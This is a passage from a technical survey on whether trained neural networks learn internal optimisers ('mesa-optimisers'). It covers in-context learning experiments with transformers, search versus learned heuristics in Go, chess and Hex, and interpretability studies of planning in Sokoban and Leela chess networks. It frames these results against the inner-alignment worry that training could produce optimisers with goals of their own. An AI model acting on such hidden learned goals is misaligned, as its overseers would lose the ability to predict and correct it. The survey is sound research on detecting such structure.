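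Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat a network's prediction as a mixture of the memory's prediction and the general method's. The memory's share after $t$ training steps is $1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$, with

$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

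Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memory's training loss is, and $K_{\text{mem}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the complexities of the two solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate the complexities by compressing the code and data each solution needs. They get the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by fitting the formula to a few training runs.

Early in training, the second term dominates and favours the simpler general method. The first term grows with $t$, so it eventually outweighs the second and favours the memory. More tasks make the memory more complex and shrink its advantage in loss, and both changes delay the switch. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving $\Delta L$ would make the switch take four times as long. With enough tasks, the switch might come too late for any realistic training run to reach it.

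With only three fitted constants, the formula very closely predicted the outputs of transformers in three settings, including for combinations of training time and number of tasks left out of the fit. In linear regression it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. This is some of the best evidence for the argument from compression, because the formula needed the complexity term to fit the data. But Wurgaft and colleagues built the bias towards simplicity into the formula and supplied the two candidate solutions. The result shows that such a bias can explain which of two known solutions a network uses, but it doesn't show that the bias would lead training to a search algorithm.

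They also dispute Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above a fixed number of tasks, extra training always helps the general method. When networks had to predict the colours of balls drawn from one of many urns, even those trained on a large number of urns drifted slowly towards the memory. If they are right, adding tasks only delays this drift for longer. The toy model fits the earlier finding better, because its break-even number of instances doesn't depend on the length of training.

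The race and the trade-off make different predictions that further experiments could test. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the general solution fades only with a penalty on the weights. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such condition. It also has no term for the random start, so it can't explain why otherwise identical training runs near the threshold split into two groups.

### A model that mathematicians can solve

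Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived the effect of variety from equations, with simulations to check them. They studied a single simplified attention layer that learns linear regression from $k$ training tasks in $d$ dimensions. As a measure of generality, they took the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. For long inputs, plenty of training data and no noise, this gap is

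$$\begin{cases} 1 - k/d & \text{if } k < d, \\ 0 & \text{if } k > d. \end{cases}$$

The gap is 0.5, half the variance of the targets, when there are half as many tasks as dimensions. It disappears once there are as many tasks as dimensions. The change is more gradual for shorter inputs, but the gap still shrinks in proportion to $d/k$, whereas a pure memory would need exponentially many tasks to close it.

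The model explains why the number of tasks required can grow only in proportion to the dimension, roughly as Raventós and colleagues observed. It doesn't explain the size of their threshold, since it would put the transition in eight dimensions at about eight tasks instead of 16,384. This is probably because such a simple layer can't compute the weighted memory. It has one small table of weights, and the tasks only affect how well training can estimate that table. A full transformer can compute the weighted memory, so it takes far more tasks before it learns the general method instead.

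More training tasks don't always help, even in this simple model. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) made some kinds of task more common in training than others. When the test tasks were of a rare kind, the error could rise with the number of training tasks, because the layer adapted more closely to the common kinds. So a procedure can work on tasks it has never seen and still be specialised for a particular mix of tasks.

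### What larger networks might do

If a larger network can store more tasks, it should need a greater variety of them in training before it stops memorising. Raventós and colleagues found that making their small network wider or deeper raised this threshold. But widening their main network had no effect, so the trend may level off. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more, which their formula represented as a weaker penalty on complexity.

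Increasing weight decay, the penalty on large weights, had the opposite effect and consistently lowered the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. This fits the idea that pressure towards simple solutions helps the general method, but the networks' predictions also got worse as weight decay increased.

In the experiments with pictures, by contrast, only the larger networks learned the general procedure. This may be because the procedures need different amounts of capacity. Even a small transformer can approximate ridge regression in eight dimensions, while learning to classify unfamiliar pictures from 99 examples probably takes much more capacity. If so, a larger network can more easily both store tasks and represent a complicated general procedure, and which effect matters more will depend on the task.

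None of these thresholds can be applied directly to language models, which are far larger than the networks in these experiments but are also trained on far more varied data. There is no count of the tasks in ordinary text to compare with 16,384.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Ridge regression finds the $w$ that minimises an error, which suggests that a network that behaves like it may be running an optimiser inside. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how this could work with linear attention, a simplified form of attention that leaves out the step that turns the attention scores into proportions.

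Start with $w = 0$ and take one step of gradient descent on the average squared error over $n$ examples. The result is

$$w = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The prediction for a new input $x$ is therefore

$$w \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

A linear attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It multiplies each example's target $y_i$ by $x_i \cdot x$, which measures how well the example's input matches the new one, and adds up the results. The step size is built into the layer's weights. The layer makes the same prediction as $w$ would, without computing $w$ explicitly.

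If the examples are again (1, 1.5) and (2, 3), the new input is 4 and $\eta/n = 0.1$, then the scores are 4 and 8, and the layer's output is $0.1 \times (1.5 \times 4 + 3 \times 8) = 3$. One step of gradient descent raises the slope from 0 to 0.75, which gives the same prediction, $0.75 \times 4 = 3$.

More layers can take more steps. The first layer also subtracts the current predictions from the examples' targets, leaving errors of 0.75 and 1.5. A second layer repeats the calculation with these errors and adds $0.1 \times (0.75 \times 4 + 1.5 \times 8) = 1.5$ to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to the right answer, 6.

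Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten dimensions and ten examples, using a new task each time. After they corrected for an arbitrary scaling, the trained weights nearly matched the ones they had worked out by hand to implement gradient descent, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way when the inputs were much larger than those in training.

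The match is not very surprising, because a layer like this can't do much else. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on linear regression data of this kind, the layer performs one gradient step when its weights are set optimally. Training therefore found the best solution available in a very restricted network, which didn't offer a choice between a search and a large collection of rules.

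Deeper networks, which had more freedom, did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could explain most of the difference by adding a correction for curvature, which adjusts the inputs so that later steps make faster progress. With ordinary attention instead of linear attention, the networks still resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

### Inside trained sequence models

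The 2022 experiments trained networks explicitly to solve regression problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) asked whether something similar would arise from predicting the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each item was a list of numbers. To generate the next item, they multiplied the current one by a hidden matrix and added some noise. They drew a new matrix for every sequence, so the network had to estimate it from the sequence itself instead of memorising it.

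They then examined the trained networks layer by layer. The first attention layer combined each item with the one before it, which produced pairs of inputs and targets like those in a regression problem. They studied the later layers with probes, which are simple linear models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal values. The deeper the layer, the more accurately the probes predicted the next item, as one would expect if each layer improved the estimate.

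Other probes found a second quantity that became clearer with depth. This was the current item after multiplication by

$$\Big(S S^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1},$$

where the columns of $S$ are the earlier items and $\lambda$ is a constant. Multiplying by this inverse corrects for the curvature of the error, so that a single gradient step lands on the ridge regression solution. In the example with two points, the curvature is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Dividing the sum $1 \times 1.5 + 2 \times 3 = 7.5$ by 5 gives the correct slope of 1.5 at once, whereas plain gradient descent only approaches it.

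The researchers built an algorithm with these two parts and tuned it to predict as well as possible, rather than to imitate the networks. With three or seven steps, its errors fell as the sequence grew longer in almost the same way as those of standard transformers with the same number of layers. In a six-layer network with linear attention, they could replace the 3,200 weights in each attention head with 16 numbers with almost no loss in performance. They also designed a layer that solves the regression problem exactly, and a two-layer network that used it outperformed the deeper standard networks.

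Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned algorithm a mesa-optimiser, a term from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper, and present it as a toy example of what that paper described. They say they have shown it only in controlled settings.

### Disputes over the algorithm

Other researchers accept that these transformers solve regression problems but disagree about the method. In 2023, Deqing Fu and colleagues argued that transformers trained on linear regression behave more like iterative Newton's method than like gradient descent. Newton's method is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. The difference shows in how fast the estimate improves from one step to the next. For the same two examples, with both methods starting from the same first estimate, the slopes are:

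| Estimate | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Second | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Third | 1.313 | 1.406 |
| Fourth | 1.406 | 1.494 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step, while Newton's method squares the relative error, taking it from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Fu and colleagues found that successive layers improved at a rate closer to that of Newton's method. Their view differs less from that of von Oswald and colleagues than the labels suggest, because the curvature correction in the 2022 and 2023 papers is also second-order information. Lu and colleagues say that researchers have no clear consensus on which algorithm full transformers use for linear regression.

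It's much less certain whether language models do anything similar. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues, also in 2023, compared what a language model learned from examples in its input with what it learned when gradient descent adjusted its weights on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently, and the order of the examples mattered more for one than for the other. Shen and colleagues also objected that the theoretical work relied on hand-built weights or on training designed for in-context learning. Their comparison is evidence against the idea that examples in the input act like ordinary training of the whole model, but it doesn't rule out a smaller optimisation inside the model, such as fitting a simple rule to features of the text.

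### Whether the general solution is an optimiser

A network that takes several gradient steps in its layers has a good claim to be an optimiser by the 2019 definition, because it represents an error over the examples and repeatedly improves an implicit model to reduce that error. A network that takes a single step is a more doubtful case, since it applies one fixed formula. A network could also get the ridge regression answer without searching, by solving the equations with Gauss–Jordan elimination.

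The weighted memory scores every stored task against the examples and gives the most weight to those that fit best, so it compares candidates more explicitly than ridge regression does. If a network did the calculation this way, the solution that researchers call memorising would be closer to a search than the general one. Variety in the training tasks led the networks to a general solution rather than a specific one, but this doesn't show that variety favours search over rules.

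Even the clearest cases differ greatly from the optimisers that worried Hubinger and colleagues. The networks make predictions by minimising an error over examples they have already received, without comparing plans or working out the consequences of actions. Their inner objective, fitting the examples, also stays close to the outer one of predicting the next value, so these experiments provide little evidence about learned optimisers with goals of their own.

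Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks but identified the solutions mainly from the networks' outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues examined the internal workings of networks that were given a new task in every sequence. So neither set of experiments shows whether the internal algorithm changes from using stored tasks to taking gradient steps as the number of tasks crosses the threshold.

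## How much search adds to a trained policy in board games

Board games allow a direct test of the claim that search has an advantage over heuristics. A trained network can choose moves by itself or guide a hand-written program that looks ahead, and comparing the results of the two methods shows how much strength the search adds.

### One network with and without search

Most of these programs use Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this new position, and the search uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. At each step, a simulation follows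 the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, $N$ is the total for the position and $c$ is a constant. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose there are two legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 80% and 20%, and $c$ is 1.5. Of the first 16 simulations, 12 tried the first move, with an average value of 0.1, and four tried the second, with an average of 0.3. The scores are 0.47 and 0.54, so the next simulation tries the second move. Without search, the program would play the first move because the network gave it the higher probability.

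In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared the two ways of playing for AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself. They used Elo ratings, in which a lead of $D$ points gives an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

per game, so a player who is 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. The network's first choices alone had a rating of 3,055. According to the formula, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. This is an extrapolation from games against programs of intermediate strength, but the advantage is clearly enormous.

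The network was still strong without search. It was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which searched using 176 graphics processors. With that gap, the network would be expected to win about 37% of its games against that version.

The first few simulations add the most. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured a small chess network with different amounts of search:

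| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 simulations added as much as the next 99,900. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points.

These gains probably overstate what a learned optimiser could achieve in one forward pass. A hand-written search can run the network thousands of times per move, whereas an internal search has to share a fixed number of layers with everything else the network computes. The networks had also already learned from search, so the comparison measures only what further search adds. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, and gradient descent adjusted the network to predict which moves the search would favour.

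### An exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks of various sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using the AlphaZero method, a successor to AlphaGo Zero's. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised a player's rating by about 500 points until the player approached perfect play.

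On the 9 × 9 board, Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. For a given strength, ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15. If a program needs 225 units of computation per move, ten times as much training reduces this to 15 units, and a hundred times as much reduces it to one unit, which means the program no longer searches.

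Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions. The same contrast appears in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model. But a 9 × 9 board has far too many positions for training to tune each one separately. Jones suggested that the exchange rate favours training because a pattern learned in one position also helps in many others, so the effective number of instances is much smaller than the number of positions.

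Which to buy then depends on how often the program will play. Let $C$ be the computation spent on training, $S$ the computation per move and $M$ the number of moves the program will ever make. Since 15 is about $10^{1.2}$, players of equal strength satisfy $S = kC^{-1.2}$ for some constant $k$. The total cost is

$$C + MS = C + MkC^{-1.2},$$

which is lowest when $C = 1.2MS$. The cheapest program therefore spends slightly more on training than on all the search it will ever do. If it has to make 100 times as many moves, it should have about eight times as much training and search about a twelfth as much per move.

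This evidence suggests that search and trained responses differ in how much compute they need, and that no level of skill requires search. However, the evidence comes from a simple game on small boards. Training a network to perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took less than three hours on one graphics card, so a hundredfold increase in training is practical. AlphaGo Zero's longest training run took 40 days, and one a hundred times as long would take 11 years.

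### Strong chess without explicit search

Chess is a harder test. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network could play it without search. The researchers trained the network on estimates from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that does search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million positions, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. At 50 milliseconds each, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor 24 years.

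They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million weights and 16 layers. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value. It doesn't explore the opponent's replies.

This program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that this label goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings run well above those from face-to-face play and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. In a tournament between programs, the program's rating was 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish it learned from. With that gap, it would score between eight and nine points in 100 games against that version. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess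 puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%.

It also used some search. The network evaluates each position separately, so in a winning position it could switch between plans without finishing any of them. The program therefore used Stockfish when the network estimated that each of its five best moves had a more than 99% chance of winning.

The network can't have relied on memorised positions, since fewer than 2% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data. In tests with smaller networks that all had the same number of weights, those with eight layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, those with 16 solved 81.3% and those with 32 solved 79.5%. Extra layers might help a network look further ahead, but with the number of weights fixed they also make it narrower, which could explain why the deepest networks didn't do best.

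The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Each played in three ways: by choosing the move its network ranked first, by choosing the move that led to the position with the highest network value, and by running a tree search of 400 simulations.

| Network | First choice | Best position after one move | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
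| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search helped both, but Leela's network came within about 50 points of AlphaZero's full search by looking just one move ahead.

A newer Leela network has since closed that gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer a better way to represent how chess squares relate to each other, and trained it to predict the moves that Leela's search favoured. It reached a rating of 2,374 when it played its first choices and 2,466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move. These ratings can be compared with those from the earlier tournament because Monroe and colleagues set the scale by giving Ruoss and colleagues' network the same 2,299. A better network also makes search stronger. The new one added more than 100 points to the full Leela program, which went on to beat Stockfish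 in the final of a computer chess cup.

Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network further by having it play itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of eight, and some of that gain probably comes from picking the best of many versions. So by 2026 the strongest networks without tree search were roughly as good as AlphaZero with tree search, but still far below the best programs that use search.

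### Where the networks fall short

A network without search does worse on longer forced mates. Before the extra training, the network that Miłosz and colleagues studied solved 99.9% of puzzles with a mate in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Part of the decline arises because the network had to find every move of the solution, but it also found the first move less often in longer mates. After the correct first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains, so dividing 58.0 by 77.2 gives a rough estimate that it found the first move 75% of the time. The same calculation for a mate in two gives 99%.

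In 71% of the puzzles the network failed, it ranked the right move second. This helps explain why a little search adds so much, because the search only has to check the few moves the network ranked highest.

However, a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at playing games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 258 points. Good play also depends on judging quiet positions with no forced win.

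In some of these positions, a network can be more accurate than a very large search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which the weaker side could hold a fortress, an arrangement of pieces the opponent cannot break through. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated the stronger side as almost certain to win. The network put the chance of a draw at 76% and gave 93% probability to the only move that saved the game. Because a fortress can hold indefinitely, searching deeper may never show that progress is impossible, whereas a network can learn to recognise the pattern.

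### Planning outside board games

A program searching in chess or Go can use the rules to work out where each move leads. DeepMind's MuZero instead learns to predict the consequences of its actions and runs a tree search on those predictions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, noted that agents without a predictive model did well in video games but were far behind the best programs in chess and Go.

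*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues, tested what search contributes to MuZero by removing it from different parts of the system. The tests covered simulated robots, Atari games, the puzzle game Sokoban, a version of Pac-Man and 9 × 9 Go. Search helped most during training, where it gave the policy better targets to learn from and led the agent to more useful experience. In most of these environments, an agent trained with search did nearly as well when it then acted from its policy alone. Shallow searches usually worked as well as deep ones, except on the tasks that required the most reasoning.

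Hamrick and colleagues also found that planning alone was not enough to perform well in unfamiliar conditions. This weakens the argument from varied tasks, which assumes that search can cope with new situations. The predictions that guide a search may fail in those situations too.

### What the 2019 suggestion predicts

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a deep Q-network with reasonable limits on its computation would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to be strong at chess. Such a network estimates the value of each possible action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Ruoss and colleagues' program chooses its moves in the same way, although its network learned from Stockfish's estimates instead of by trial and error. A network of roughly the kind Hubinger and colleagues discussed can therefore play chess well, at least by human standards.

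The network may do so by searching internally, as they expected, or by using a large collection of heuristics that they underestimated. Heuristics that cover short combinations better than long ones would explain the decline on longer mates, but so would an internal search whose depth is limited by the network's number of layers. Success on new positions doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, since both a search and a good set of heuristics can generalise. Ratings can't show which method a network uses, because they depend only on the moves it chooses.

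The way these networks are trained doesn't settle whether they search internally either. Hubinger and colleagues thought that adding a hand-written search to a system might reduce the benefit of learning one, which would make internal search less likely in Leela's network. But that network is trained to predict the result of a search, so any internal look-ahead that improved its predictions would lower the loss. That leaves examining the computation itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) does this and reports that a Leela network does look ahead, but that its learned preferences can override the result.

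## What game-playing networks compute inside

The most detailed studies of what game-playing networks compute internally concern networks that solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the network that guides Leela Chess Zero.

### Probes and interventions

The values that a network's units take for a particular input are its activations. Researchers can read information off them with a probe, the kind of simple trained model that von Oswald and colleagues used on sequence models. If $g$ is a list of activations, a linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score

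$$s_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and chooses the answer with the highest score. If a probe can tell which way a box will move twenty steps from now, the activations contain information about that future move.

A powerful probe might compute the answer by itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes that read the raw input or a network with random weights. Information can also be present without affecting the output. To test whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing some activations and observing the output. One method replaces $g$ with $g + w_k$, which raises the probe's score for answer $k$ by $\|w_k\|^2$. If the network relies on this information, it should now act as if $k$ were true. Two other methods are ablation, which sets activations or connections to zero, and activation patching, which inserts activations from a different input.

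### A network trained to push boxes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this puzzle by reinforcement learning, in which the only feedback is a reward. The network earned ten points for finishing a level and one for each box it put on a target, and lost a small amount for every step. The researchers did not build in a planner or a model of the game's rules. The network has three layers that run three times per move, and it carries its activations over to the next move. Each layer is laid out like the board, with the same units and weights at every square.

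After a billion steps of training, the recurrent network solved 99% of new levels. A deep feedforward network solved 96%, and three networks whose designs imitate planning algorithms solved between 56% and 84%. The recurrent network did almost as well on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

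Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. Networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share, even of those levels, than networks trained on more. The researchers suggest that a larger set works as a natural curriculum, in which success on some levels helps the network progress to harder ones. If so, variety made a good solution easier to reach, as the small rings did in Abbe and colleagues' experiments. Variety has a different benefit in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, where it makes search score better than rules.

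Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and investigated why extra time helps. Making the network stand still for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

The network had also learned to give itself more time. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though it lost points for every step. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the network made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem mainly to give the network more time to compute. This fits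 a procedure that improves its answer step by step, but it doesn't show what the procedure is.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the activations of another network of this design. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only one layer's 32 activations for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself.

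When the researchers drew the probe outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. With a similar probe, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

Bush and colleagues then watched the routes develop. Several grew at once, some forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. This is called bidirectional search, and it can save a lot of work. On an open grid, 841 squares lie within 20 steps of a given square, but only 221 lie within 10. Two searches that meet halfway along a 20-step route therefore cover about half as many squares as one search that goes the whole way.

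The network also revised its routes. In one level it first formed an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. In another it changed which target a box would go to. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but this part of their evidence consists of individual examples.

Their interventions are more systematic. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. When the choice concerned the player's own path, the network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random changes of a similar size. When the choice concerned a box's path, the success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for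 random changes. The arrows that the probes read off the activations also changed to the long route.

These levels were simple, with 25 hand-made layouts of each type in eight orientations. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make a box move in a particular wrong direction and succeeded 49% of the time. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted any change of direction that didn't leave the box obviously stuck. The network often replaced a bad imposed plan with a better one as soon as the intervention stopped.

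### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network constructs it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of this question by examining the weights. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which hold parts of routes. Each channel consists of one unit repeated at every square, and a high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what the path channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10%.

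The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. It marks squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Small patterns of weights, called plan-extension kernels, copy each mark to the next square along its direction. Some extend routes forward and others extend them backward. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route goes straight on where it can.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. These stop the route and then spread back along it, erasing the part that failed so that another route can replace it.
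4. If two directions compete on the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger one is left.

The researchers tested the last two stages by interfering with them. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active. In another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

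The kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, so the network has learned part of a world model without being given one. But the learned algorithm is less general than a textbook one. To run the network on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones it trained on, the researchers had to replace its final layers with a probe that chooses the move. The modified network solved one difficult maze-like level at 20 × 20 but failed on a 40 × 40 version, because the marks faded as the routes grew and no route could extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

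The researchers partly fixed the problem by multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2, which supports this diagnosis. The marks lasted longer, and the network solved the 40 × 40 level. On much larger levels the routes faded again, and larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic. Training had tuned the procedure to the distances in the training levels, much as the path-merging transformers learned to look only slightly further ahead than their examples required.

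### Whether this counts as a search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest value. They found no activations that represented the value of each plan. Also, the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which A* has to examine more positions.

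A year later, a team with many of the same members found the competition between routes and argued that the network is a mesa-optimiser. The disagreement is about what this competition measures. Taufeeque and colleagues compare a route's strength to a value, because targets strengthen routes and obstacles weaken them. But it is an odd value, because it doesn't depend on the route's length, even though every step loses points.

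The network normally chooses short routes only because they tend to connect first. Researchers showed this by drawing two unfinished routes into its memory, one that would be 13 squares long when complete and one that would be 7. When each was two squares short of the target, the network finished both and chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

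This is weaker evidence against search than it may seem, because breadth-first search, a standard example of search, also finds a shortest route by reaching it first, without comparing lengths. The Sokoban network builds alternative routes towards marked targets, discards the ones that fail and selects among the rest. That is considerably closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition than the maze-solver DT-Net, whose outputs matched a rule that never compares two routes. It is doubtful whether the Sokoban network has the explicitly represented objective that the definition requires. The network marks where the boxes should go, but its bias towards quick solutions exists only in how fast the routes grow.

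### Future moves in a chess network

Chess is a harder case because the rules are more complicated and an opponent replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a 15-layer transformer from Leela without Leela's usual tree search. The transformer has one token for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

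The researchers wanted positions in which heuristics would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move and removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve. They also removed those that the stronger network got wrong, since there was no reason to expect its activations to represent the right continuation. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it finds the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

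The researchers tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly changed the strong network's answer but hardly affected the weak one's, so that the change would affect look-ahead more than simple heuristics. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing its activations for one square with those from the altered position.

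They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct move. Patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. When that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands are excluded, the most influential remaining square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

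The final layers read the choice of move from the first move's square, so information about the third move has to reach that square. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries it there. They cut the single connection between the two squares in that head, one of about 1.5 million attention scores. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

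Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They then blocked the heads that matched the piece making the third move. For a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

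Finally, they trained a probe that starts from the first move's square and scores each of the other squares as a possible landing place for the third move. It picked the correct square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose the present one. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares that line with others.

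### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to later moves and to positions with two good choices. Probes could find the landing square of the fifth move and, with low accuracy, the seventh. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves, so the network seems to use some of the same components to look different numbers of moves ahead.

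Which parts of the network matter depends heavily on the type of position. That head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate than when it doesn't. In puzzles where the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. This could mean that the network has a general procedure spread over many heads, or a set of specialised procedures for common tactics.

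To look for evidence that the network compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two moves a probability of about one half. Damaging the activations for the square where one line's third move lands often made the network more likely to start the other line. So the network stores information about both lines, and the information about each affects its choice.

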